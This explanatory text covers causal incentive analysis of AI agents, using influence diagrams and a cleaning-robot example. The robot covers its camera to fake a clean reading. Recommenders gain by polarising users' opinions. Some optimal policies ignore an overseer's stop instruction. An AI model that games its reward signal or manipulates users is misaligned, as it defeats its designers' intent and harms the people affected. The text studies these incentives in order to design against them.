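Here V\* is the expected utility of an optimal policy. The two diagrams are otherwise identical. X cannot be a descendant of D, because the added link would create a cycle. For example, the cleaning robot cannot read the camera's evaluation of its action before it acts.

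So far the robot has chosen its action blind. Suppose it can now look at the floor first.

| | Design A (paid for a "clean" reading) | Design B (paid for a clean floor) |
|---|---|---|
| Best action if the floor is dirty (probability 0.6) | Cover, worth 0.90 | Clean, worth 0.60 |
| Best action if the floor is clean (probability 0.4) | Wait, worth 1 | Wait, worth 1 |
| Expected utility when the robot sees the floor | 0.94 | 0.76 |
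| Expected utility when the robot is blind | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Value of information | **0.04** | **0.08** |

The value of information is never negative for a lone agent, because it can always ignore what it sees. Shachter interprets this value as the most a decision-maker should pay for the observation. Both robots gain by looking, but under design B the robot learns when to clean, while under design A it learns when it doesn't need to cover the camera. A positive value of information therefore shows that a fact helps the agent achieve its objective, but not whether the agent will use it in a way the designer likes.

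### What it means for a graph to admit an incentive

Under design B, the value of knowing the floor's state is highest, at 0.15, when the probability of dirt is 0.25. At that probability, a robot that cannot see the floor is indifferent between cleaning and waiting. If the brushes work less than one time in five, cleaning has lower expected utility than waiting, even on a dirty floor. The robot then waits whatever it sees, so the value of information is zero.

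The graph is the same in all these cases. It *admits* the incentive because at least one assignment of numbers produces it. A graphical criterion tests whether a graph admits an incentive, using only the nodes and arrows. The criterion is *sound* if no assignment of numbers produces an incentive that it rules out. It is *complete* if it rules out every incentive that no assignment produces. Nobody can improve on a criterion that is both sound and complete without using more information than the graph contains.

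If the path that an incentive needs is missing, such a test rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are. Finding the path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, since the robot with worn brushes has the path but not the incentive.

### d-separation

The criterion for value of information uses *d-separation*, a rule for reading off a graph whether one variable can carry information about another when some variables are already known. It considers every path between the two variables, including paths that go against the arrows. Whether a path carries information depends on the nodes in the middle of it, which come in three kinds:

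- **Chain**, A → B → C. A carries information about C unless B is known. The floor's state before the robot acts is evidence about the camera reading, but not for someone who already knows the floor's final state and the camera's condition.
- **Fork**, A ← B → C. A carries information about C unless B is known. If muddy boots leave footprints in the hall and dirt in the room, the footprints are evidence about the room, but not for someone who already knows about the boots.
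- **Collider**, A → B ← C. A carries no information about C unless B, or a descendant of B, is known. In Shachter's example, a cold and a cat allergy can both cause sneezing. The two are unrelated until a visitor to a friend's house starts to sneeze. If she then notices scratched furniture, which suggests a cat, a cold becomes less likely.

A path is *active* given a set of known variables if none of its chain or fork nodes is in the set and each of its colliders is in the set or has a descendant in it. Two variables outside the set are *d-connected* given the set if at least one path between them is active, and *d-separated* otherwise. D-separated variables are independent given the known variables under every assignment of numbers, while d-connected variables are dependent given the known variables under at least one assignment.

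### The criterion

For a diagram with one decision, the test is to add the link X → D and then ask whether X is d-connected to any utility node downstream of D, given D and the agent's other observations. The graph admits positive value of information for X if and only if

$$X \not\perp U^D \mid \{D\} \cup \mathrm{Pa}^D \setminus \{X\}$$

where U^D is the set of utility nodes that descend from D, Pa^D is the set of observations, and the crossed-out symbol means "is not d-separated from". An observation that passes the test is *requisite*, and one that fails is *nonrequisite*.

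Only utility nodes downstream of the decision count, because information about a payment the agent cannot affect does not help it choose. If the owner credits the robot with a bonus on sunny days whatever it does, a weather forecast helps predict the robot's total utility but does not help it decide whether to clean. An earlier algorithm of Shachter's sometimes marked useless observations as requisite. Nielsen and Jensen (2013) found an example in *Welldefined Decision Scenarios*, a 1999 conference paper later put online, and traced the error to utilities that do not affect the best choice.

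Everitt and colleagues gave a way to run the test by hand in their 2019 paper:

1. Mark D and all the observations except X.
2. Follow the arrows forward from D to a utility node.
3. From there, go backward against the arrows without passing through a marked node. At any unmarked node it is possible to turn and go forward.
4. When going forward, stop at any marked node and turn backward again.
5. If some route reaches X, the graph admits value of information for X.

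For the blind robot under design B, a route goes from the utility node back to *floor after* and then to *floor before*. Under design A, the route also passes through *camera reading*. Both graphs therefore admit value of information for the floor's initial state, which matches the table. If the robot can see the floor, footprints in the hall are nonrequisite, because every route from the utility node to the footprints runs through *floor before*, which now has a mark.

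Colliders can make an observation useful even though it has no connection of its own to the payment. Suppose that the robot under design B cannot see the floor but can see a warning light, which comes on if the floor is dirty or if the light's battery is low. The battery is low half the time, whether or not the floor is dirty. To decide whether the robot could gain by checking the battery as well, follow the path

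battery → light ← floor before → floor after → utility.

The light is a collider and the robot has observed it, so the path is active and the graph admits value of information for the battery. With the usual numbers, however, the value of that information is zero. When the light is on, the floor is dirty with probability 0.75. Learning that the battery is low would reduce this to 0.6, and learning that it is fine would raise it to 1. The robot should clean in every case, since cleaning has the higher expected utility whenever the probability of dirt is above 0.25. If the floor starts out dirty with probability 0.2 instead, seeing the light on raises this to one third and the robot cleans. If it then learns that the battery is low, the probability drops back to 0.2 and the robot should wait. Knowing the battery's state now raises the robot's expected utility by 0.02, from 0.84 to 0.86.

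The test also applies to variables that the agent cannot observe in the diagram. In an example from the 2019 paper, a system recommends how many calories a user should eat, based on a step count from a fitness tracker. The system cannot observe the user's physical activity, but the graph admits value of information for it. The paper gives two interpretations of such a result. The system may partly infer the activity from the step count, or it may find a way to observe it that the designer left out of the diagram, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards. An estimate of walking distance based only on the step count would be useless to the system because it already has the step count.

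### Why the criterion is sound and complete

The criterion is sound because, when X is d-separated from the downstream utilities given D and the other observations, each option's expected utility given those observations is the same for every value of X. An option that is best for one value of X is therefore best for all of them. An agent that cannot see X can follow the optimal policy for any fixed value of X and lose no expected utility.

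An agent that can ignore any one of several observations cannot always ignore them all. If the robot has two identical dirt sensors, it can do without either of them but not without both. Both sensors are effects of the floor's state, which the robot cannot see, so each remains d-connected to the utility when the other is known, and the criterion classifies both as requisite. Everitt and colleagues show in *Agent Incentives* that an agent can always ignore all its nonrequisite observations together and still act optimally.

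Researchers had proved soundness by the late 1990s. Completeness is harder to prove, because d-connection guarantees only that the utility depends on X for some choice of probabilities and utility functions. But the agent gains from knowing X only if X changes which option is best. For example, with a dirt probability of 0.6, the battery changes the robot's chance of being paid but not its best action.

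Nielsen and Jensen's 1999 attempt at a proof has a gap at this point. It assumes that a variable is required for a decision if the probabilities of a relevant utility vary with it. Everitt and colleagues object that this shows only that the utility depends on the variable. They also found an error in the wording of the criterion, which conditions on all the observations, including the one being tested, but not on the decision. A variable in the conditioning set is d-separated from everything, so every observation would count as useless if the criterion were read literally.

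Everitt and colleagues filled the gap by constructing suitable numbers for any graph that passes the test. Such a graph has an active path that carries information from X to a utility node, and a directed path that carries the effect of the decision to the same node. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) illustrates the idea with the simplest case, in which X is a coin toss and the agent earns 1 for calling it correctly. An agent that sees the coin earns 1 and an agent that doesn't earns 0.5 on average, so the value of information is 0.5.

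When the path contains colliders, the construction encodes information so that variables reveal it only in combination. In the battery example, suppose the floor's state and the battery's state are each a fair coin toss, and the light comes on exactly when the two tosses match. The robot gets a utility of 1 for cleaning a dirty floor or leaving a clean one alone, and 0 otherwise. Neither the light nor the battery's state is informative about the floor on its own, but together they reveal whether it is dirty. Knowing the battery's state as well as the light therefore raises expected utility from 0.5 to 1. No real robot has these numbers, but completeness requires only that they exist. Two other groups independently found the same result in 2020.

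Value of information can be admitted and yet absent for a whole range of numbers. If the robot's worn brushes work one time in ten, waiting is clearly best whether the floor is dirty or clean, so the value of information is zero and stays zero if the numbers change slightly. The 2019 paper suggests that admitted incentives might nearly always be present, because a theorem by Christopher Meek could probably be adapted to incentives. That theorem implies that d-connected variables are dependent under almost all probability distributions, but the robot is a counterexample to the adapted version for value of information.

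The test gives only a yes or a no. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) calculates the largest factor by which extra information could multiply the agent's expected payoff, across all non-negative payoffs, with the probabilities and the agent's existing knowledge held fixed. The factor is 2 for a buyer who cannot tell a good used car from an equally likely bad one. It is also 2 for a robot that cannot tell a dirty floor from a clean one, although under design B looking multiplies expected utility by only 1.12. This factor is much harder to compute than d-separation, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. When the extra information removes all uncertainty about the past, deciding whether the factor reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every large problem.

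### Response incentives

A designer may care less about what an agent would like to know than about what will sway its decisions. A policy *responds* to a variable X if setting X to some value would change the decision in at least one situation:

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

Here ε is a setting of the noise variables in the structural model, and D_x is the decision after the intervention do(X = x). There is a *response incentive* on X if every optimal policy responds to X. The agent chooses its policy before the intervention and cannot revise it afterwards. The definition requires every optimal policy to respond because an agent that is indifferent between two options might choose between them based on something irrelevant.

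To test for response incentives, the designer first removes the information links from all nonrequisite observations, which gives the *minimal reduction* of the graph. The original graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D. The criterion is sound because some optimal policy uses only the requisite observations, and without such a path X cannot affect what that policy does. To prove that the criterion is complete, Everitt and colleagues use the same code-like construction as before.

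Suppose the robot under design B sees both the floor and the footprints in the hall, and muddy boots dirty the floor and leave the footprints. The footprints are nonrequisite, so we remove their link to the decision. The path from boots to floor to decision remains, so the robot has a response incentive on the boots. It has none on the footprints, so fake footprints give it no reason to clean. If the robot could see only the footprints, their link would stay, and fake ones would give it a reason to clean.

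Neither incentive implies the other. A robot that can see the floor gains nothing by knowing about the boots, yet its decision responds to them. A blind robot would gain by knowing the floor's initial state, but it cannot respond to that state because no path leads from the state to its decision.

Designers want some response incentives, such as an incentive for a system to respond to its shutdown button. Carey and colleagues point out that if a human overseer's instruction cannot reach the decision through a useful observation, some optimal policy ignores the instruction. Even if such a path exists, the system may respond badly. Everitt, Fox and colleagues in the Causal Incentives Working Group note that the graph shows only whether an agent has an incentive to respond, not whether it will respond appropriately. For example, a robot could respond to its owner's command to stop by speeding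 up.

### Predicting grades

In other settings, a response incentive is a warning sign. In the *Agent Incentives* version of the grade-prediction example, the model sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. In this imaginary population, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their university grade, but gender affects none of these.

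High school is requisite, because the path from high school through education and grade to accuracy is active. Gender is nonrequisite, because its only arrow leads to the prediction. The minimal reduction therefore keeps the link from high school to the prediction and drops the one from gender. The reduced graph contains a directed path from race through high school to the prediction, so the original graph admits a response incentive on race. It admits none on gender, even though gender is an input to the model and race isn't.

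This bears on a standard definition of fairness. A policy π is *counterfactually fair* with respect to an attribute A if changing the attribute would not change the probability of any decision d:

$$P_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid o, a) = P_\pi(D = d \mid o, a)$$

for all values a and a′ of the attribute and all observations o that can occur with a. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to A if and only if there is a response incentive on A. One direction is immediate, since a policy that never responds to A is fair. For the other, suppose that some optimal policy is fair. It may choose at random, but whenever changing A changes what it observes, it must still choose among the same options as before. A policy that always takes the first of those options, in some fixed order, is also optimal and does not respond to A at all.

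An older test checks only whether the attribute is an ancestor of the decision. Race and gender both are, so by that test the model could be unfair about either. The response incentive criterion shows that the model can maximise accuracy without being unfair about gender, but may have to be unfair about race to do so.

Whether it does so depends on the numbers. Suppose half the applicants come from each of two schools, and 70% of students from the first and 40% from the second earn high grades. The most accurate model predicts high grades for the first school and low grades for the second, and is right 65% of the time. If race affects who attends which school, this model is counterfactually unfair. If 60% of students from the second school earn high grades instead, the most accurate model predicts high grades for everyone. The response incentive then disappears, although the graph still admits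 one.

The paper's remedy is to remove high school from the model's inputs. This leaves no useful observation, so the response incentive on race also disappears. In the example with 70% and 40%, accuracy falls from 65% to 55%. Race now has value of information, which it lacked when high school was an input. This is a sign that adding an input correlated with race, such as a postcode, could bring the unfairness back.

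Value of information can also distinguish two motives that lead to the same kind of response. In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley admitted men at a higher rate than women because women tended to apply to more competitive departments. The 2019 paper describes two hypothetical universities that both base admissions on the applicant's choice of department. The first does so to fill the right number of places in each department, and the second to covertly skew the balance of men and women. In both, gender influences the decision through the choice of department. But only the second university could gain by learning an applicant's gender, because the first has no use for it once it knows the department.

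### More than one decision

The post by Everitt, Fox and colleagues describes two ways to reduce a problem with several decisions to a single decision. One holds the policies for all other decisions fixed, which is unrealistic if the agent would adapt them to a new observation. The other treats the choice of the whole policy as one decision, but then the analysis no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to.

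*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) avoids both compromises. A diagram is *soluble* if its decisions have an order in which the agent can choose each one optimally without knowing which rules it followed for the earlier ones. To check this, one adds to each decision a parent that represents its rule. For each decision, the rules for earlier decisions must be d-separated from the utilities downstream of it, given the decision and its observations. Every diagram in which the agent remembers all its past choices and observations is soluble, and so are some in which it forgets.

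In a soluble diagram, an observation of a chance node can have positive value of information for a decision if and only if its link to the decision remains after all nonrequisite links are removed. The links are removed one at a time, and the rest are rechecked after each removal because removing one link can make another nonrequisite. The order of removal does not affect the result. Nilsson and Lauritzen proved the criterion sound in 2000. The 2022 paper proved it complete and added it to the PyCID library.

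This proof needs more than the construction for single decisions. Suppose an agent sees a coin in the morning and again in the evening, makes a choice each time, and earns 1 if its evening choice matches the coin. It does not need to look in the morning. Van Merwijk and colleagues therefore make the later choice reveal the earlier one. In a version of their example, the agent's morning choice determines which of two hidden bits it will see. In the evening it names one of the bits and states its value. It earns 1 if the value is right and another 1 if the bit's number matches the coin. To be sure of earning 2, it must know in the morning which bit to uncover. If it sees the coin only in the evening, it can earn at most 1.75 on average.

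The paper applies the criterion to a robot that doesn't know what a human values and receives an order from that human before each action. Applying the criterion removes none of the links from orders to actions, so the orders can have positive value of information. This supports an earlier claim that such a robot can learn about its reward from what people tell it to do.

The theorem doesn't cover an agent's memories of its own past decisions. Suppose an agent makes two choices, has no other observations, and earns 1 if the choices match. From the graph, it looks as if remembering the first choice could help with the second. But the agent can plan in advance to choose the same option both times, so the memory is worthless.

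Such a memory can be valuable in an *insoluble* diagram. Carey and colleagues describe an agent that sees a coin before its first decision, and sees only that decision before making its second. It earns 1 if the second decision matches the coin. The agent can use its first decision to record the coin's result, which raises expected utility from 0.5 to 1. The diagram is insoluble because the best second decision depends on how the agent encoded the result in the first.

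Lee and Bareinboim published a sound criterion for such diagrams in 2020. Carey and colleagues prove that one of its conditions is necessary in the following sense. If the condition fails for every observation in a graph, and each observation also passes the simpler tests, then each observation is valuable for some choice of numbers. Such proofs are difficult mainly because an agent may use an earlier decision to send itself the same information. Their construction makes the message too small to carry that information, for example by giving the earlier decision one bit when the fact takes two. It remains an open question whether the whole criterion is complete. When the 2022 paper appeared, there was no criterion for response incentives in diagrams with several decisions, and van Merwijk and colleagues left that extension to future work.

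## Finding what the agent gains by controlling

An agent can gain by changing its surroundings as well as by learning about them. Under design A the cleaning robot covers its camera, and under design B it cleans the floor. In both cases it influences a variable to earn its reward, but the owner only wanted it to clean the floor. A designer therefore needs to know which variables an agent would benefit from controlling, and which of those its decision can influence.

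### Value of control

The value of control of a variable X, the gain from also being able to set how X behaves, can be written as

$$\mathrm{VoC}(X) = \max_{\pi,\, g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g}] \;-\; \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]$$

Here g is a new rule for X, and U_g is the utility once g replaces the old rule. The new rule can depend only on X's existing parents. The agent chooses g and its own policy together, and replacing the rule does not in itself reduce utility. The agent could always keep the old rule, so the value of control is never negative.

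For the blind robot under design A, controlling the camera's condition is worth 0.10, as calculated earlier. Controlling the reading, or the floor's state before or after the robot acts, is worth the same, because each would also guarantee a "clean" reading at no cost. Under design B, the robot can earn at most 0.68. Controlling the floor's state, before or after the robot acts, would raise this to 1 and is therefore worth 0.32. Controlling the camera's condition or the reading is worth nothing, because the payment no longer depends on either.

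A graph admits positive value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction, the graph without nonrequisite information links, has a directed path from X to a utility node. This test is simpler than the one for value of information because influence flows only along the arrows, while information can also flow against them. For example, muddy footprints in the hall are evidence about the floor, so a blind robot could gain by seeing them, but not by wiping them away.

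The reduction matters when a path runs through the decision. If the robot sees both the floor and the footprints, the full graph has a path from the footprints through the decision to the utility. The reduction removes this path because the footprints are nonrequisite.

The proof that the criterion is sound uses the same fact. Suppose the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to a utility node, and X gets a new rule. Some optimal policy under the new rule uses only requisite observations. Under that policy X has no effect on utility, so the policy gives the same expected utility under the old rule. Therefore no new rule for X can raise the agent's maximum expected utility.

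In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues distinguished two ways an agent can benefit from control. In their fitness-tracker example, the system that recommends calories would benefit from making the user more active, because activity directly improves fitness. It would also benefit from better tracker firmware, but only because a more accurate step count would lead to better recommendations.

The robot that sees only the warning light, which also comes on when its battery is low, has the second kind of reason. Under design B its best policy is to clean when the light is on, which earns 0.72. If it could keep the battery from ever getting low, the light would come on exactly when the floor was dirty, and the robot would earn 0.76. Controlling the battery is therefore worth 0.04, even though, with these numbers, knowing the battery's state is worth nothing.

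### Variables the agent cannot reach

A positive value of control does not predict what an agent will do. Under design B, controlling the floor's initial state would be worth as much to the robot as controlling its final state, but the robot acts too late to change the initial state. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it could not bring that about.

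Value of control is still useful when the designer is unsure of the graph. The 2019 paper mentions that a suitable sequence of moves can make a Super Mario game run arbitrary code. A diagram of the game would probably have left out the arrow from the player's moves to the game's program. If an agent would gain by controlling a variable that seems out of reach in the diagram, it may start to control that variable if a missing route like this exists, so the designer has reason to protect it.

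### Instrumental control incentives

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X when its decision can change its expected utility through X. We can test for this by letting the agent follow an optimal policy while giving X the value it would have had if the agent had chosen some other option d. If the expected utility changes, the incentive is present.

Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe an incentive to control a variable X by giving the agent two copies of its decision. The first copy affects the world only through X, and the second affects it in every other way. The agent has an incentive to control X if changing the first copy alone changes the utility.

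In symbols, X_d is the value that X would have taken under decision d, and U_{X_d} is the utility when X takes that value while everything else follows the actual policy. Such an expression is called a *nested counterfactual*, because the value in one hypothetical case comes from another. For an agent that has observed o, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π\*, some decision d gives

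$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid o\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid o\,]$$

Under design A, the blind robot's optimal policy is to cover the camera, which gives an expected utility of 0.90. Let d be waiting, and let X be the camera's condition. Suppose the robot chooses to cover the camera, but the camera stays uncovered, as it would if the robot had waited. The robot still loses 0.1 for covering, and the reading is "clean" only when the floor is clean, which has probability 0.4. Expected utility falls to 0.30, so the incentive is present.

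Now let X be the floor's final state, and let d be cleaning. The floor is clean with probability 0.88 instead of 0.40, but the camera is covered and reads "clean" either way, so expected utility stays at 0.90. It also stays the same if d is waiting, so the robot has no instrumental control incentive on the floor.

| Variable | Value of control, A | Instrumental control incentive, A | Value of control, B | Instrumental control incentive, B |
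|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor before | 0.10 | No | 0.32 | No |
| Floor after | 0.10 | No | 0.32 | Yes |
| Camera condition | 0.10 | Yes | 0 | No |
| Camera reading | 0.10 | Yes | 0 | No |

Under design A, all four variables have the same value of control, although the robot uses its decision to influence only the camera and its reading.

The graphical test is short. A graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X:

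$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

Each dashed arrow stands for a directed path, which may run through other nodes. The test is sound because, if no such path exists, either no directed path leads from D to X or none leads from X to a utility node. In the first case, the decision cannot affect X, so X_d always equals X. In the second, X cannot affect the utility, so its value makes no difference. The two expectations are therefore equal in both cases, whatever the numbers.

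To prove that the test is complete, Everitt and colleagues take any graph with the required path and assign numbers that produce the incentive. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is always 0. The agent chooses 0 or 1 and its utility equals its choice, so the optimal choice is 1. If X instead took the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0, the utility would be 0.

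Under design A, a path from the decision to the utility runs through the floor's final state and the reading, so the graph allows an incentive to control the floor, although the robot doesn't have one. It would have one if the cover were transparent and made no difference to the reading. The robot would then clean and get an expected utility of 0.68, which would fall to 0.20 if the floor stayed as it would be had the robot waited. A designer can therefore create the incentive by changing the numbers, without changing the graph.

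The test can miss an incentive when another part of the system adapts to the agent. In an *actor-critic* system, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score. The action affects the state of the world, but the diagram has no arrow from the state to that score, so the test finds no incentive for the actor to control the state. Yet the critic learns to predict the real reward, which depends on the state, so an actor that seeks high scores behaves as if it were trying to control the state. The working group suggests using the single-decision test only if no other mechanism in the system adapts to the change under consideration.

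### How the definition developed

The 2019 paper defined a single concept, the *intervention incentive*, as positive value of control. How to interpret the result depended on whether the variable was downstream of the decision, but the definition did not include this distinction. As Carey and Langlois's chess example shows, the definition also overstated the incentives that shape an agent's choices.

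Carey and colleagues therefore proposed the *control incentive* in 2020. They introduced a nested counterfactual, which requires the decision to affect a variable X and X to affect the utility. The earlier criterion required only a path between X and a utility node, while the new one requires a path from the decision through X to a utility node.

The 2021 paper renamed this the instrumental control incentive and kept "value of control" as a separate term. It also defined the incentive for a particular situation, whereas the 2020 version required only that every optimal policy have some situation in which the influence mattered. The difference matters when the robot under design A can see the floor. If the floor is dirty, the robot covers the camera and has an incentive on the camera's condition. If the floor is clean, it waits and has no such incentive, because covering the camera would not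 change the reading.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) later extends the definition and the criterion to sets of variables, to cover cases where variables affect utility only when changed together. Suppose two cameras watch the same floor, one action covers both, and the robot earns its payment if either camera reads "clean". Uncovering one camera leaves the robot's expected utility at 0.90, so it has no incentive on either camera's condition alone. Uncovering both lowers it to 0.30, so by the extended definition the robot has an incentive on the pair.

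### Side effects

An agent may reliably change something without gaining anything from the change. Suppose the brushes are loud enough to wake the neighbours. Under design B, every optimal policy makes the noise and wakes them, but the noise has no path to the robot's utility, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the neighbours' sleep.

Carey's thesis introduces the *impact incentive* to cover such cases. It applies to variables under an instrumental control incentive and to those that an agent affects as a predictable side effect of acting optimally. A designer who wants to prevent every kind of harm needs this broader concept, but the instrumental control incentive is better for checking whether an agent uses something as a means to its end.

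### Intention

Saying that an agent has an incentive to influence something is close to saying that it intends to influence it. In 2015 Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used influence diagrams to define a human decision-maker's intentions as the nodes that an optimal policy is meant to influence. Everitt and colleagues thought this definition was more refined than their own concept of an incentive, because it includes only the nodes that determine what the agent does, but they found it incompletely formalised.

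*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) formally defines intention in terms of an agent's reasons. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some alternative action would be at least as good as the one it took, were that outcome guaranteed. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the money were guaranteed. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still want to start the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

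The definition applies to particular outcomes, whereas an incentive applies to a variable. In another of the paper's examples, a robotic surgeon performs a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. The surgeon has an instrumental control incentive on a single variable, the patient's survival. The surgeon intended the outcome if the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon caused the death without intending it, because withholding surgery would be no better if the patient were guaranteed to die without it.

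An agent can also have several reasons for an action, none of which is enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed whatever the agent did, would make another action just as good. For Alice, that set includes all three benefits but not the newsletter the charity also sends her.

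Their definition replaces one that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018, which could attribute intentions to an agent that had no influence on the outcome. Suppose a recommender earns utility from viewing time, and users sometimes fall asleep with the app running. If users falling asleep is the best outcome for the recommender, the older definition implies that it intends the viewing time it gets from them. The newer definition does not imply this, because those users would have fallen asleep whatever the recommender showed.

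A diagram used to analyse intention must represent the agent's own beliefs. Ward and colleagues use a well-known case from philosophy in which Louis, driving nervously to kill his uncle, runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis does not intend this death, because he does not know who the pedestrian is.

Carey compares intention with incentives by distinguishing two tests. Let π\* be the policy the agent follows and π′ a worse alternative. *Additive* intent, which corresponds to the definition by Ward and colleagues, gives the worse policy the better policy's effect on X. *Subtractive* intent takes that effect away from the better policy:

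$$\text{additive: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U_{X_{\pi^*}}] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U] \qquad\quad \text{subtractive: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_{\pi'}}] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U]$$

In both tests, X must belong to a smallest set of variables for which the inequality holds. Under design A, a waiting robot whose camera was covered anyway would earn 1, more than 0.90. A covering robot whose camera stayed uncovered would earn 0.30, less than the 0.40 for waiting. The robot therefore intends to influence the camera's condition in both senses. Subtractive intent is closer to the instrumental control incentive, because both start with the optimal policy and change its effect on X.

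Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, so a missing path from the decision through X to a utility node rules out both. With particular numbers, however, either can be present without the other:

- With two cameras, the robot has no incentive on the first camera's condition alone, but it does intend to cover it. If that camera were sure to be covered, the robot would prefer to wait.
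- Suppose that under design B cleaning leaves the floor wet, which costs the robot another 0.1. Cleaning is still best, at 0.58. If the floor stayed dry, as it would under waiting, the robot would earn 0.68. There is an incentive on wetness, because the definition counts any change in utility, including a loss that the agent puts up with. But the robot doesn't intend to wet the floor, since a guarantee of a wet floor would give it no reason to stop cleaning.

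### The content recommender

The recommender described earlier is the standard example of an unwanted control incentive. It earns utility from clicks, and its posts can change the user's opinions. Every variable in its diagram has potential value of control, including the user's original opinions. But only the clicks and the user's later opinions lie on a directed path from the decision to the utility, so only they admit an instrumental control incentive.

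Suppose the recommender can show balanced or polarising posts. With their original opinions, users would click on 50% of the balanced posts and 40% of the polarising ones. Balanced posts leave opinions unchanged, while a series of polarising posts changes them, and users then click on 70% of the polarising posts. The recommender therefore shows polarising posts. If it still showed them but opinions were as they would be after balanced posts, its click rate would fall from 70% to 40%, so it has an instrumental control incentive on opinions.

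Although the designers cannot stop posts from affecting opinions, they can keep the changed opinions from affecting the utility. The repair outlined earlier does this by rewarding clicks predicted from the original opinions. Balanced posts then score 50% and polarising posts 40%, so the recommender shows balanced ones. It still has an incentive to influence the predicted clicks, so it continues to look for posts that suit the user.

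A prediction model trained on users whose opinions had already changed would predict 70% for polarising posts and bring back the old behaviour. To avoid this, Carey and colleagues suggest training it on users who have each seen only one post, or using a model that treats posts as independent.

In Carey's thesis, the recommender instead earns utility from the clicks its posts would get if the user had previously seen only *inert* posts, which do not change opinions. Nobody can observe these clicks, because the real user has seen the real posts. Carey cites Carroll and colleagues (2022), who showed how to estimate such clicks under certain assumptions by inferring a user's opinions from gradual shifts in behaviour over long sequences of interactions.

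Even with a perfect prediction model, the repaired recommender can still change users' opinions. If users with their original opinions would click on 60% of the polarising posts, the recommender would choose those posts and opinions would change as a side effect. Carey and colleagues describe this as a problem of proxies. An incentive on one variable can lead to the same decisions as an incentive on another, in which case removing the second incentive makes no practical difference.

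The recommender's repair cuts the path between opinions and utility. A designer can also cut the path between the decision and the variable. For example, a question-answering system that is rewarded for correct predictions has an incentive to influence the world with its answers. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may panic and make the prediction come true. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues analyse a proposal by Stuart Armstrong called a *counterfactual oracle*, which chooses at random between two modes. In one, people read the answer and the system's reward is always zero. In the other, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later scores it against what happened. The system can therefore influence the world only in the first mode, where it gains nothing by doing so.

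### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the fix for the recommender. They address parts of the world they call *delicate*, where a good reward is hard to write down and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately influencing them. A user's political beliefs are an example. A designer may be unable to rank beliefs, or may think it wrong to try, and so can't penalise bad changes.

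Instead, the designer removes the agent's reason to influence the delicate variables. A *path-specific objective* scores an action by its effect on utility along approved paths only. For an action a, a default action ā and delicate variables Z, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{a,\; Z_{\bar a}}\,\big]$$

This is the expected utility if the agent takes action a while the delicate variables take the values they would have had under the default. The agent's action has no path to those values, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate variables.

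If the camera's condition is delicate under design A and waiting is the default, the objective treats the camera as uncovered whatever the robot does. Covering scores 0.30, waiting 0.40 and cleaning 0.68, so the robot cleans, even though it can still cover the camera and its reward depends on the reading.

The robot's incentives depend on the choice of default. With covering as the default, the objective treats the camera as always covered, so cleaning scores 0.80, covering 0.90 and waiting 1. Because waiting scores highest, the robot has no reason to cover the camera, but it also has no reason to clean.

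For decisions over several steps, Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the delicate variables' values:

- Simulate what would happen under a trusted policy. They consider this the most principled method, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- Use a separate rule for how the delicate variables normally change.
- Keep the variables at their present values, which works if they would change little anyway. The recommender's repair is of this kind.

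The values must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

Such an agent doesn't try to keep the delicate variables constant, and it can adapt when they change. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person blocks the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the short route appears blocked, so the agent takes the long one. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.

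Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. In the simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see, and those who get good recommendations return more often. The training process periodically replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best, which favours those that make users' tastes more predictable. They changed the score used for this selection to exclude the recommenders' effects on preferences. All three methods reduced the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time.

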